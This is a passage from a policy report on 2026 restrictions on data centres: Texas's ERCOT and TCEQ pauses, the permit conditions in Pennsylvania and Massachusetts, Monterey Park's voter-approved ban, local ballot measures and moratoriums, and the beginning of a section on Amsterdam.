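Hundreds of projects early in the process are waiting for a final classification, but most of them were at least months away from using any power. The pause more immediately affects developers who have finished everything except energisation. In August, 17 such projects, mostly data centres, expected to start up before the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand would reach 6,608 MW over about five years.

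### Why much of the queue may never be built

Abbott justified the audit by the size of the connection queue, which had passed 474,000 MW. About 90% of the requests came from data centres. ERCOT's record peak demand, set on August 10, 2023, is 85,508 MW:

474,000 MW ÷ 85,508 MW ≈ 5.5.

The queue was about 410,000 MW on April 1, when ERCOT's chief executive presented Vegas (2026), *ERCOT Update*, to a state senate committee. Over the next four months it grew by 64,000 MW, which is three quarters of the grid's record peak demand.

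Few people expect developers to build everything they have requested power for. A request costs little compared with a data centre, and an early place in the queue can be valuable, so a developer may apply at several sites while intending to build on only one. Some apply before they have a customer, financing or firm rights to the land, and others hope to sell a site with a power connection to a technology company. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) cites experts who think a substantial part of the queue may be speculative or duplicated.

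Speculative requests also make demand forecasts less reliable. Forecasts available in June implied that Texas would have to more than quadruple its electricity production within six years. ERCOT, which produces the forecasts, considers them wrong because so many data centres request connections prematurely, as Cobler (2026) reported in *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. Planners who trust the requests risk the same stranded assets as in New York, but discounting them too heavily would leave the grid unready when real projects arrive.

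Texas was already trying to screen out weak projects before Abbott's letter. State law required the PUC to make large users disclose whether they had similar requests elsewhere in Texas, and the commission has until December 2026 to finish the rules, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Depending on their route into Batch Zero, developers must also show that they control the site, have ordered equipment with long delivery times, have signed construction contracts or have a customer for the computing space.

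Early results suggest that many applicants were poorly prepared. ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the computer models that developers submit to show how their projects would behave on the grid, and only about 18% were acceptable the first time. In another 21 requests, developers asked ERCOT to waive the requirement for a qualifying study, which it did not plan to do. But a faulty model is weak evidence that a project is speculative. ERCOT noted that developers had submitted their data in very different ways, and it gives them 24 days to correct mistakes.

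The 474,000 MW figure is thus a poor reason to stop approvals, because it mostly measures requests. The 17 projects that are ready to energise are a better reason, because they account for only 1.4% of the queue but their eventual demand equals almost 8% of the record peak. However, they have already passed ERCOT's stability assessment, so connecting them should pose less risk to the grid than their size suggests.

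### Whether a directive is enough

Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the directive "all hat and no cattle", meaning all show and no substance. He wanted "laws with teeth" and complained that hyperscale projects would continue in the meantime, TechSpot reported. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, said the pause came too late and called for an emergency executive order to stop data centres until the legislature met, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers*.

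Miller is right that a letter has limits, since it cannot repeal a tax exemption or create a new standard for cooling systems. According to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026), Abbott planned to ask the legislature to require water-efficient cooling and the reporting of electricity and water use, adopt protections for communities, and repeal some tax exemptions. The sales tax exemptions for data centres cost the state an estimated $14.6 million in the two-year budget for 2014–2015 and are projected to cost $3.3 billion in 2028–2029.

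But a law would have taken longer. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and the next begins in January 2027. Abbott could have called a special session, but ERCOT paused the batch study the same day he sent his letter. Troutman Pepper Locke thinks the PUC is likely to ask the new legislature for more authority over data centres, which suggests that the commission's present powers fall short of what the state now wants to do.

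Data centre operators including Skybox and Mara publicly committed to Abbott's standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that industry leaders praised the audit, while policy specialists doubted it would slow construction much. The praise probably has a commercial motive, because a developer with land, money and a customer loses a few months but gains if the audit removes weaker rivals for the same grid capacity.

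The pause could delay about 300 large data centres, but many others fall outside it, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). These include smaller sites and data centres that generate all their own electricity, which don't need ERCOT's approval to connect. Data centres that generate their own electricity usually need an air pollution permit for their generators, though, and Abbott extended the pause to those permits seven weeks after ordering it.

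### The pause on environmental permits

On September 21, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) "to halt all permits sought by data centers". The agency handles permits for air pollution and for rainwater runoff from construction sites. This extension of the pause brought Texas closer to New York's approach, but it proved difficult to enforce.

A month later, the watchdog groups FracTracker and Public Citizen counted 35 steps that TCEQ had taken on data centre permits since the letter. TCEQ had fast-tracked 14 applications or assigned engineers to them, approved stormwater coverage for 11, certified emissions estimates for seven and published notices for three (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*).

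Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause covered only the approval of permits, so staff could keep processing them, and that "no permits have been approved". That may explain the public notices and the assignment of engineers, but it is much harder to reconcile with the 11 stormwater approvals. TCEQ later said it had suspended the permits issued despite the pause, and it shut down its automated electronic filing system so that staff would have to check applications on paper, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

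This part of the pause ended in mid-November. Abbott's office told TCEQ on November 13 that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and TCEQ resumed its normal reviews. Public Citizen objected that nobody had shown the results to the communities concerned or explained how the results would affect permits. The objection is strong because ERCOT had not yet published its report. Abbott had told TCEQ to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", but in the same letter he also wrote of waiting until the information "is acquired", and his office evidently applied the looser condition.

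### Where the pause stands in December 2026

The pause on grid approvals has lasted longer. ERCOT said in August that it would not let large data centres energise until it had finished the eligibility check. It is due to report on that check and on community impacts on December 10, and the PUC is due to discuss the findings on December 17. On that timetable, the 17 completed projects were still waiting in early December. By November 5, ERCOT had received answers from 93% of the 465 projects in the community impact review, and about 30 had not replied.

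Projects in Batch Zero face a longer wait, because resuming approvals will not make up for lost time. ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, told the PUC in August that the study would miss its April 2027 deadline. Developers cannot know how much power they will get until the study is finished, and many will struggle to sign customers or arrange loans before then.

The election has made the end of the pause less certain. Hinojosa defeated Abbott on November 3 after promising an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature protected Texans. She wants a law requiring data centre companies to hire union labour and stop using non-disclosure agreements, which can keep residents from learning about a project. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, responded that its members would keep building, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

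Hinojosa does not take office until January. If the PUC accepts the audit on December 17, ERCOT could approve some or all of the 17 completed projects before January. A new pause would do little about data centres already running, but it could still delay Batch Zero. The regular legislative session lasts at most 140 days, so a moratorium tied to a new law could continue into the summer of 2027, or longer if legislators fail to agree on the law.

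## Conditions on new projects in Pennsylvania and Massachusetts

In 2026, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts attached conditions to permits for large data centres rather than pausing them. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania signed his order on August 18, and Governor Maura Healey of Massachusetts signed hers on September 8. Both are Democrats who were running for re-election. Their orders cover data centres with a peak demand above 25 MW, half of New York's threshold, and under both, local approval comes before state permits. But a developer in Pennsylvania can decline most of the conditions if it accepts a longer wait for permits and gives up a tax exemption.

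### Pennsylvania's two routes to a permit

Shapiro announced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards in February as voluntary commitments. His administration published them in full on May 27, along with a planning toolkit for municipalities, according to PA Environment Daily's *Gov. Shapiro Releases Full Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development Standards* (2026). Legislation to make the standards binding passed the state House but died in the Republican-controlled Senate, as PhillyVoice (2026) reported. Shapiro then added the standards to the Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) permit process.

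Under the standards, developers must pay the full cost of the power plants, lines and other infrastructure their projects need. They must hire and train local workers, sign community benefit agreements, and consult residents early enough for them to influence major design decisions. They must also meet environmental standards, including strict water conservation.

A developer accepts all this by signing a consent order and agreement, an enforceable contract with DEP that carries penalties. The department released a 33-page template on the day of the order, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). Another law firm's analysis, Saul Ewing's *Pennsylvania data center order makes consent agreements key*, explains that a developer must secure enough new generating capacity to cover the site's peak demand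 and enough new electricity to match its annual consumption. The template also has escalating requirements for "Clean Firm Energy", from sources such as renewables and battery storage.

The text of the order, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026), leaves developers a choice about signing:

| | Developer signs | Developer does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| DEP starts its review | As applications arrive | After local approvals and any water or wastewater authorisation |
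| DEP issues permits | One at a time, after local approvals | Only after it has reviewed every application |
| State programmes for timely decisions | Apply, counted from local approval | Do not apply |
| GRID standards | Binding | Not binding |

If local approval takes 12 months and state review takes nine, a developer who signs can go through both at once and might have its permits soon after the town's decision. A developer who does not sign would wait at least 21 months and could not start earthworks while DEP was still reviewing the backup generators.

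The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's official announcement, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026), opens by saying that the Department of Environmental Protection will review applications only from developers who have made a binding commitment. This overstates the order, as the announcement later makes clear. DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania executive order establishes state compliance framework* (2026) describes the standards as "functional permitting conditions", which seems right for a company in a hurry to open an AI data centre but less so for one that can wait.

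The tax rules may put more pressure on developers than the delay does. Pennsylvania exempts data centre equipment from sales tax, and the Department of Revenue must now require new applicants for the exemption to comply with the GRID standards. Without the exemption, an operator would pay $60 million in tax on $1 billion of servers at the state's 6% rate, and would pay tax again on replacements every few years.

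To prove local approval, a developer must give DEP documents showing that the project fits the local comprehensive plan and has all required zoning and subdivision approvals. A project that spans several municipalities needs approvals from each. The order does not call for a vote of residents.

This gives towns only a limited veto, because Pennsylvania courts do not let a municipality exclude a lawful land use entirely, and officials generally have to approve a project that meets their ordinance. It does change the order of approvals, since a developer can no longer come to a town meeting with state permits already in hand. Some towns may have less information as a result. Saul Ewing notes that when a developer does not sign, the municipality has to decide without input from DEP.

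Shapiro also removed all data centres from the PA Permit Fast Track Program, a 2024 scheme to speed up selected projects. In his February budget address, he had offered fast-tracked permits to developers who followed the GRID standards, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development*. Developers who make those commitments now get only the ordinary review, which is still quicker than the alternative.

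Other provisions make information public. DEP must maintain a map of proposed data centres and their permits. By July 1, 2027, and every year after that, operators of existing data centres must report their monthly electricity, gas and water use, their water sources and their parent company. State law already required an energy and water report, so the reporting provision mostly directs DEP to enforce that requirement.

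### Non-disclosure agreements

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract to keep information secret. Developers ask officials to sign one to keep rivals from learning their plans and landowners from raising prices. As a result, the public may not learn who is behind a project, or how much water and power it would use, until shortly before a vote.

Project Blue, a data centre planned near Tucson, Arizona, became a prominent example. Pima County officials had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the developer, and in June 2025 the county's supervisors voted to sell land for the project while its intended user was still secret. A month later, the news site Arizona Luminaria used county records to identify the user as Amazon Web Services. In August, Tucson's city council voted unanimously not to go ahead with the project.

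Neither governor's ban would have prevented this. Shapiro's applies to agencies under his jurisdiction, and Healey's to agreements between state agencies and data centres. Counties and towns can still sign such agreements, although Massachusetts advises them not to. Developers can still demand secrecy from landowners and contractors.

### What a governor's order can require

Like Hochul in New York, Shapiro and Healey can direct state agencies but cannot change a statute. They also cannot order a private company to sign an agreement or a town to approve or reject a project.

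Shapiro's order relies partly on Pennsylvania's Municipalities Planning Code, under which state agencies "shall consider and may rely upon" local plans and zoning when they review permits. Whether this lets DEP refuse even to open an application is debatable. A developer who had declined the agreement would have the most reason to challenge such a refusal in court. The tax condition is open to a similar challenge, because the legislature created the exemption but the Department of Revenue is adding a requirement through forms and guidelines.

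Under the order, DEP can write the GRID standards into permits only "to the extent permitted by law". Residents cannot sue to enforce the order, and a later governor can rescind it. The order also excludes related infrastructure that is not itself a data centre, according to *DEP Update*, a department presentation (Robinson, 2026). How much the order covers could depend heavily on whether DEP counts a gas plant built to serve a data centre as part of the project.

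Shapiro has to persuade the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission on electricity prices. His order tells the state's Special Counsel for Energy Affordability to argue for rules under which utilities would cut off data centres before other customers in an emergency, unless those data centres had secured new capacity for their entire demand. The counsel must also argue that data centres should bear the cost of special auctions run by PJM, the regional grid operator, for new power plants.

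Pennsylvania justifies these rules by arguing that data centres already raise other customers' bills. PJM runs regular auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand is high. The order, citing PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions, or 46%, to data centres. Permit conditions on new projects can do little to reduce costs customers already pay, so the commission's decisions may affect household bills more than the GRID standards do.

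### Massachusetts's clean electricity rule

Healey's June pause on applications for the data centre tax exemption had little immediate effect on developers. The legislature created the 20-year exemption in 2024, but final regulations opened it only a month before the pause, and nobody had applied yet, according to GBH's *Healey slams brakes on data center tax incentives* (2026).

On June 25, the day of the pause, Healey also released a framework, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Healey-Driscoll Administration Statement of Expectations for Responsible Data Center Development and Operations*. It was guidance until September 8, when she made it a condition of state permits in an executive order, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *No. 658* (2026). The August 19 edition of the Reuters list predates the order and so does not include it.

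The Massachusetts order took effect when it was signed. It covers new data centres with a peak demand above 25 MW and expansions that add more than 25 MW, according to a law firm's summary, Pierce Atwood's *Governor Healey Issues Executive Order Establishing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). *Massachusetts Establishes New Framework for Data Center Development* (Baddour, Connelly and Shepherd, 2026) notes exemptions for certain college, medical and academic research facilities.

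Under the central condition, Massachusetts's environment department must write rules requiring each covered project to procure enough new clean electricity generation to match its annual consumption. The state's Clean Energy Standard determines what counts as clean, which is a wider category than renewable because it can include nuclear power and large hydroelectric dams. The generation must be new because a data centre that bought the output of an existing wind farm would leave other customers to replace it, perhaps with gas. It can be anywhere that can deliver power to the New England grid, whereas Dublin's new rules call for generation on site.

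Even a site just above the threshold would need a lot of new generation. A 30 MW data centre running at 70% of its maximum draws 21 MW on average. Solar panels in New England produce perhaps 15% of their maximum output over a year, so matching that consumption would take

21 MW ÷ 0.15 = 140 MW of solar panels.

Because the match is only annual, the data centre could still draw power from gas plants on a winter evening and add to the peak. Pennsylvania's template addresses this more directly by requiring new capacity for the peak as well.

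A developer who procures too little clean electricity must pay into a Ratepayer Protection Fund, which will reduce electricity supply costs for all customers. Massachusetts has until December 31, 2026 to set the payment. If the payment is low, developers may simply pay it and build no clean generation. A high payment could stop projects, particularly while the Trump administration opposes the offshore wind farms the state was counting on.

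*Massachusetts Will Require New Data Centers to Use Clean Energy* (Ryan and Chediak, 2026) reports that the state's clean supply requirement appears to be unique among US states. Pennsylvania's template agreement also contains one, but developers can avoid it by not signing.

The framework also covers water, air, noise and disclosure. It says developers should show that there is enough water for both the project and existing users, use efficient cooling such as closed-loop systems where feasible, and find alternatives to diesel backup generators. They should also disclose whether they have requested more than one grid connection, which would help planners spot the kind of duplicate requests that inflate the queue in Texas. But the framework presents many of these measures as examples of what developers "should" do, so it is unclear how many a project must adopt to get a permit. On labour,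 the order only tells agencies to encourage practices such as local hiring and apprenticeships.

Communities approve a project through a community benefits agreement, in which the developer promises, for example, investment or better infrastructure. The state's Office of Environmental Justice and Equity decides whether the agreement meets state standards. "Unless a community says yes to a data center, we are saying no," Healey said, as quoted in WHDH's *Healey signs order requiring data centers to receive local approval*.

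This could give a town more power than Pennsylvania's order does, because the town could refuse to sign even if its zoning allowed the project. The Massachusetts Municipal Association, which represents local governments, says the agreement is with the host community. Pierce Atwood says it is with "key stakeholders", which leaves some doubt about whether the town government itself has to sign.

It is also unclear how the order treats projects already under way. GBH's *Data centers will be subjected to local approvals under Healey order* (2026) reported that pending data centres would need agreements. Pierce Atwood notes that Healey said the order would apply only prospectively, but considers the practical effect uncertain. The firm also warns that the order cannot bypass the legislative process, and the framework states that some of its aims need legislation.

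### Reactions and first results

Construction unions backed Shapiro. Rob Bair, president of the Pennsylvania State Building and Construction Trades Council, called the governor's approach "reasonable" and "measured" and said it gave responsible developers a way to build. His members do the building, so they have an interest in conditions rather than a halt. The state association of township supervisors thanked Shapiro for leaving land-use decisions to local officials. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the order "a strong start" but said there was more to do.

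All three statements come from the governor's announcement, which includes no comments from critics. It mentions support for the standards from industry leaders but quotes no developer. Shapiro's Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, went further, calling for a pause on data centre development, according to E&E News' *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers*.

Environmental groups in Massachusetts welcomed Healey's order but found it incomplete. The Conservation Law Foundation objects in *Healey Executive Order Strengthens Data Center Safeguards, but Gaps Remain* (2026) that the order leaves existing harms unresolved. Such harms are in dispute in Lowell, where residents are suing the state over the expansion of a data centre. In *AI data centers are coming for Massachusetts*, Tyndal (2026) also called the order an important step but not enough.

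The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Gov. Healey Data Center Executive Order Can Strengthen Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) urges legislators to add stronger protections to a bill that they were due to vote on before the end of the year. Pierce Atwood's land-use lawyers said they appreciated the governor's effort to set guardrails but had doubts about her legal power to do so by executive order. A law would answer much of that objection.

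Early accounts of the two orders name no project that either state has approved, changed or refused under the new terms. As a baseline, Pennsylvania's figures from the day of signing show more than 100 proposed projects in public databases. Developers of 58 had discussed permits with DEP, 15 had applied for at least one permit, and only five had everything they needed for their first phase. The order cites 20 facilities with applications, perhaps because some projects include several facilities.

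Those five projects got their permits under the old rules, but any new application for a later phase would fall under the order. The other ten applicants can continue with the applications they had already filed and face the new conditions only on permits they had not yet requested. A test case may take longer to arise in Massachusetts, where high energy and property costs have kept most investment away. Healey said she wanted rules in place before developers became more interested.

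## Monterey Park's ban and other US local votes

Voters in Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people just east of Los Angeles, permanently banned data centres on June 2, 2026. The city appears to be the first in the US to do so by popular vote. Hundreds of other towns and counties had already restricted data centres, mostly through temporary pauses imposed by their councils. By early November, US voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres and chosen tighter control in all but one.

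### The Saturn Street project

The ban grew out of a dispute over a data centre that HMC StratCap, an investment firm, applied to build in a business park at 1977 Saturn Street. A recently upgraded substation nearby was a major draw for developers, according to Bisnow's *Monterey Park Votes To Explore A Permanent Data Center Ban*.

The proposed data centre would have covered 247,480 square feet, according to the City of Monterey Park's *1977 Saturn Data Center City Council Public Hearing Notice November 19 2025* (2025). Its peak demand would have been about 50 MW, roughly New York's threshold, and it would have brought the city about $5 million a year in tax, as Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports. That comes to about $83 per resident. The data centre would have used three times as much electricity as the rest of Monterey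 Park and stood less than 500 feet from the nearest home, according to a Los Angeles Times report republished by Governing as *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers*.

City planners handled the application for two years before it came to the council. Many residents heard about it only in late 2025, by word of mouth or on social media. By then the city had completed an environmental study, which found that the project would do no significant harm if the developer took certain precautions. Hundreds of people went to council meetings to object, citing noise, air pollution and electricity rates.

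In December, HMC StratCap agreed to prepare a full environmental impact report, a more detailed study. It withdrew the project about three months later, apparently before finishing the report, so the city's reassuring findings and the residents' fears were never thoroughly tested. At a council meeting in February, building workers had urged the city to drop the idea of a ballot measure and go ahead with the full report, according to Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to draft ballot measure banning data centers* (2026).

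### The threatened lawsuit

The council adopted a 45-day moratorium on January 21. Two weeks later, the company's lawyers sent it a letter, which is attached to the City of Monterey Park's *Response to Your February 4, 2026 Letter Regarding Agenda Item 9.A* (2026). They argued that a ban would be an unconstitutional taking, so the city would have to compensate the owner for the restriction's effect on its property. They also accused the council of giving in to public pressure against its own evidence, and of singling out their client, whose data centre was the only one proposed in the city.

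The taking claim looks weak. HMC StratCap could still use the land for something else, and in 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The lawyers had better evidence that the council was reacting to one project, since it was the only one proposed. But a city may change its rules because a proposal has alerted it to a problem, as long as the new rules apply to everyone and have a reasonable purpose.

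Karl Berger, the city attorney, replied that the project needed a zoning change and a development agreement. Both are legislative decisions, which courts rarely overturn. In March he added that HMC StratCap did not appear to have a legally vested project, according to LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers*. A vested right lets a developer finish a project under the old rules. In California, a developer usually gains this right only after obtaining a building permit and doing substantial work, and the company had only an application.

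The company said it had bought the land in December 2024 after the city gave "assurances about the viability of data center development". Informal encouragement from officials seldom creates a vested right, but it helps explain why the company felt badly treated. Later in March the company withdrew its application and said it would not contest the ballot measure, according to LAist's *Developer pulls Monterey Park data center plan after backlash*. Neither Governing nor Fox Business mentions a lawsuit in its account of the June result.

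### What Measure NDC prohibits

The ballot measure, Measure NDC, bans all data centres in the city. The full text, published with the City of Monterey Park's *Resolution No. 2026-R5* (2026), defines a data centre as a building, group of buildings or "dedicated space within a building" that houses a large group of networked computers for the remote storage, processing or distribution of large amounts of data.

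The measure has no threshold in megawatts or floor area. Earlier wording would have covered only projects of one acre or more, but the council had staff remove that limit before it voted on March 4, according to CALÒ News. A developer therefore cannot avoid the ban by building a smaller site, as one can in New York by staying at 49 MW. However, the measure does not specify how many computers make a "large group". A company's own server room probably falls outside the ban because it does not serve remote users on a large scale, but somebody will have to decide the cases in between, and the text requires them to interpret the measure broadly.

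The ballot question gave reasons for voting yes. It asked whether to prohibit data centres "to protect air quality, drinking water resources and public health" and to prevent effects on electricity and water rates. No organised campaign opposed it. The official result was 10,321 votes to 1,362, or 88.34% in favour.

A more neutral question and a funded opposition would probably have made the result closer, but would have been very unlikely to change the outcome. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said afterwards that the ban signalled that the area was "closed for business" and would send jobs and tax revenue elsewhere. It had little reason to spend money on a campaign once the only developer had left.

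### Why the council asked the voters

Monterey Park's council could have restricted data centres without an election, and it was already doing so. California cities can adopt an emergency moratorium if four fifths of the council agree. The moratorium initially lasts 45 days, and extensions can bring the total to two years. On March 4, the council extended its moratorium to January 2027. Further extensions could have kept developers out until early 2028 at the latest.

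A zoning ordinance has no such time limit, but three of the five council members could repeal it after the next election. Measure NDC instead amends the city's general plan, which sets the permitted land uses and which zoning must follow. Voters approved the relevant part of the plan in 2020. Berger (2026), in *Response to March 5, 2026 Correspondence Regarding Citywide Data Center Prohibition*, told a lawyer who wanted changes to the measure that only voters could amend this part. He had described it at the council meeting as the city's "land-use constitution".

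The measure protects the ban if the council changes. Amy Wong, a co-founder of San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action, which campaigned for the measure, said developers could no longer overturn the ban by paying to elect friendly candidates.

But the council also loses the power to make exceptions. It might need another election to allow a small data centre that reused its heat and ran on clean electricity, or even just to clarify what "large" means.

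The ban is "permanent" in that it has no end date and the council cannot lift it alone. Voters can repeal it by a simple majority, the same threshold required to adopt it. The council could put repeal on the ballot, or residents could by petition. A court could strike the measure down, and the state legislature could override it, as it has overridden many local limits on housing.

The council drafted matching changes to the zoning code that removed data centres from the uses allowed in the Saturn Street business park and backdated the change to June 2023, according to a meeting transcript published by City Council Transcripts (2026). June 2023 was 18 months before HMC StratCap bought its land. The backdating was presumably meant to weaken any claim that the company had relied on the old zoning, although a court might not have accepted it.

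Accounts differ on when the council's ban began. *Governing* reports that the council had banned data centres by ordinance before the election. But a state filing, the City of Monterey Park's *Implement Measure NDC to Become Effective the Same Date as Measure NDC* (2026), describes an ordinance that would take effect only if voters approved the measure. In either case, the moratorium applied until the ban took effect.

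Neighbouring Alhambra soon followed. Gile (2026) reports in *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot* that the city council banned data centres in a zoning code update, then put a ban on the November ballot.

### The November ballot measures

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections, listed five local measures in an April version of *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. By November it had counted at least 50 in 13 states, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Voters had decided 47 of these by November 4 and chose tighter control in 46.

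Forty-one of the votes took place on November 3. The breakdown below is based on *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The figures of 10 and 13 were calculated by subtraction.

| Result on November 3 | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban approved | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban approved | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Other limit or statement of opposition approved | 10 | Various |
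| Measure that would have helped development rejected | 13 | Various |
| Review requirement rejected | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota |

Only 17 of the 41 votes produced a ban of any kind. Ballotpedia counts a result as favouring limits if voters approve a restriction or reject a measure that would have helped data centres, and it includes advisory measures (Ballotpedia News, 2026). Boulder City, Nevada, for example, asked voters whether to allow data centres in one valley. A majority for "no" would count as favouring limits, even though it would leave the existing rules unchanged.

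Some measures do not mention data centres in their main provision. In spring, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure requiring the city to get voter approval before creating any special tax district worth more than $10 million. Cities use these districts to pay for infrastructure out of the extra tax a new project brings in. A data centre prompted the measure, but it would also apply to a large factory or housing development. The share in favour was well below Monterey Park's, but the two votes carry equal weight in the count.

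Americans are also less united than the 46 victories suggest. Local measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have organised or a council has already turned against data centres, while places that welcome them have little reason to hold a vote. A Gallup poll cited in *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* (Stan, 2026) found that 71% of Americans oppose data centres in their area. That is still a large majority, and it is a better guide to national opinion than the 98% success rate in local votes.

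Eleven of the 17 bans were in Ohio. Local campaigns are attractive there partly because they need far fewer signatures than statewide ones. Opponents of a rezoning in Wilmington had to collect 1,122 signatures to force a referendum, while a proposed statewide ban on data centres above 25 MW needed 413,487 to qualify for the ballot.

Getting enough signatures does not guarantee a vote. In Marana, Arizona, residents submitted about 2,800 signatures against the rezoning of 600 acres, but the town clerk rejected the petitions because they lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, opponents tried to force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre, but a judge ruled that the city's ordinance was not subject to a referendum. The council in Mason, Michigan, avoided a vote by repealing its data centre rules, which opponents considered too weak. The mayor said that waiting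 for the election would have left the rules suspended for five months, while the council could pass new ones at its next meeting.

### Pauses by city councils

Most local restrictions still come from councils. In Boise, Idaho, Mayor Lauren McLean proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 6, and the council approved it with immediate effect on November 10, a week after the elections. The city had no applications for such projects, so the moratorium has not stopped any known project. Boise also avoided the kind of dispute that Monterey Park had with HMC StratCap, because no developer had yet spent money on a plan the city would then block.

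In Memphis, Tennessee, near where xAI runs its gas turbines, a proposed 18-month moratorium failed in a 6–6 council vote. On October 20, the council passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5. The pause would end in early March 2027 if counted from that day. The council discussed possible zoning standards on November 9 but did not vote on any.

On November 9, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its data centre moratorium to June 30, 2027. Until then, the city will not accept applications for rezoning or building permits to build, expand or operate a data centre. Officials said they needed more time to consider regulations.

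Marshalltown, Iowa, shows why councils often ask for more time. In August it adopted a four-month moratorium to write rules on issues from noise to wastewater. On November 9, after more than three hours of debate, the council sent part of the proposed rules back to its planning commission. The four months would end in December, so the city had little time left to finish.

Greenwood presents these steps as part of a backlash that continued after the elections. But three of the four cities had begun theirs before November 3, and the mayor of Boise, the only city to start afterwards, blamed the lack of a statewide moratorium. It is therefore hard to tell how much the ballot results influenced any of them.

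### About 500 restrictions, counted in different ways

News organisations have tried to count all such measures and arrived at similar totals. In August, Stan reported figures from The Information, a technology news site, and Heatmap News, which covers energy and climate. In October, the broadcaster Scripps published its own figure in ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

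| Tally | Reported | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | August 10 | Jurisdictions that ban or restrict new data centres | More than 500 |
| Heatmap | August 10 | Restrictive local laws, in 42 states | More than 530 |
| Scripps | October 7 | Towns, cities and counties that have passed a moratorium or ban | Nearly 500 |

The totals differ partly because some count jurisdictions and others count laws. Monterey Park adopted a moratorium, extended it, wrote a zoning ordinance and held a vote. It is one jurisdiction, but those actions could count as up to four laws, depending on how Heatmap treats extensions. The Information and Heatmap also count any kind of restriction, which could include a noise limit or a minimum distance from homes, while Scripps counts only moratoriums and bans.

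The Scripps total is the most puzzling because it is the latest and the lowest. The Information found more than 150 new local bans in July. At that pace, its total would have reached about 800 by early October. Scripps's narrower definition probably explains most of the gap, but the pace may also have slowed, and Scripps may have left out expired pauses.

Stan's headline misleadingly calls the 500 measures "bans", though most of them are not. Aton found in August that local moratoriums were mostly pauses while officials wrote standards. Some will end in rules that allow data centres under certain conditions, and a developer may prefer clear rules to an unpredictable hearing. In the meantime, companies must follow hundreds of local processes, each with its own officials to persuade, which adds time and expense.

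The United States has nearly 39,000 county, municipal and township governments, so 500 is about 1.3% of them. The share is presumably higher among places that developers want, with large sites near high-capacity power lines. None of the totals adjusts for this, or separates places with several pending projects from those with none, such as Boise.

### The limits of local power

A city can restrict data centres only within its own borders. Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park, all close to Monterey Park, have adopted moratoriums, but four other cities in the area are trying to attract data centres and other industry with faster permits and tax incentives. One of them, the City of Industry, has only about 300 permanent residents, and tens of thousands of people commute there to work. Few residents have objected, and most of the opposition comes from people in surrounding communities, who would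 share the air pollution but can't vote in the City of Industry.

Some local governments have little power to block data centres. Texas counties generally cannot zone land, so residents outside city limits may have no local body that can refuse a data centre because of its location. Pennsylvania towns can zone, but the courts bar them from excluding a lawful land use, so a citywide ban like Monterey Park's would probably fail there.

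State legislatures can usually override a local moratorium, a zoning rule or even a popular vote, because local governments in the United States generally get their authority from the state. West Virginia's legislature justified its law against local limits by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, according to The Regulatory Review. Legislators can use these national concerns to argue that one county should not be able to block a project on which the whole country depends. The argument is weaker because most developers can choose among many sites, and the noise and demand for water remain local wherever they build.

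Residents can still go to court when a state or town favours a project. In some communities, opponents have sued, arguing that officials skipped required steps in the permit process. Some states have responded by requiring fewer steps, which leaves fewer procedural mistakes to challenge. Opponents in those states may have to win over the legislature before a local vote can stop a project.

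## Amsterdam's stop on new data centres and the Dutch national rule

Amsterdam first stopped new data centres in July 2019, seven years before New York did. Reuters included the city in its 2026 lists, but the current ban dates from June 2025, and the city appears to have adopted no new restriction since. Developers who applied early enough can still build. Two of their projects would each use almost as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households.

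### From a one-year pause to a ban

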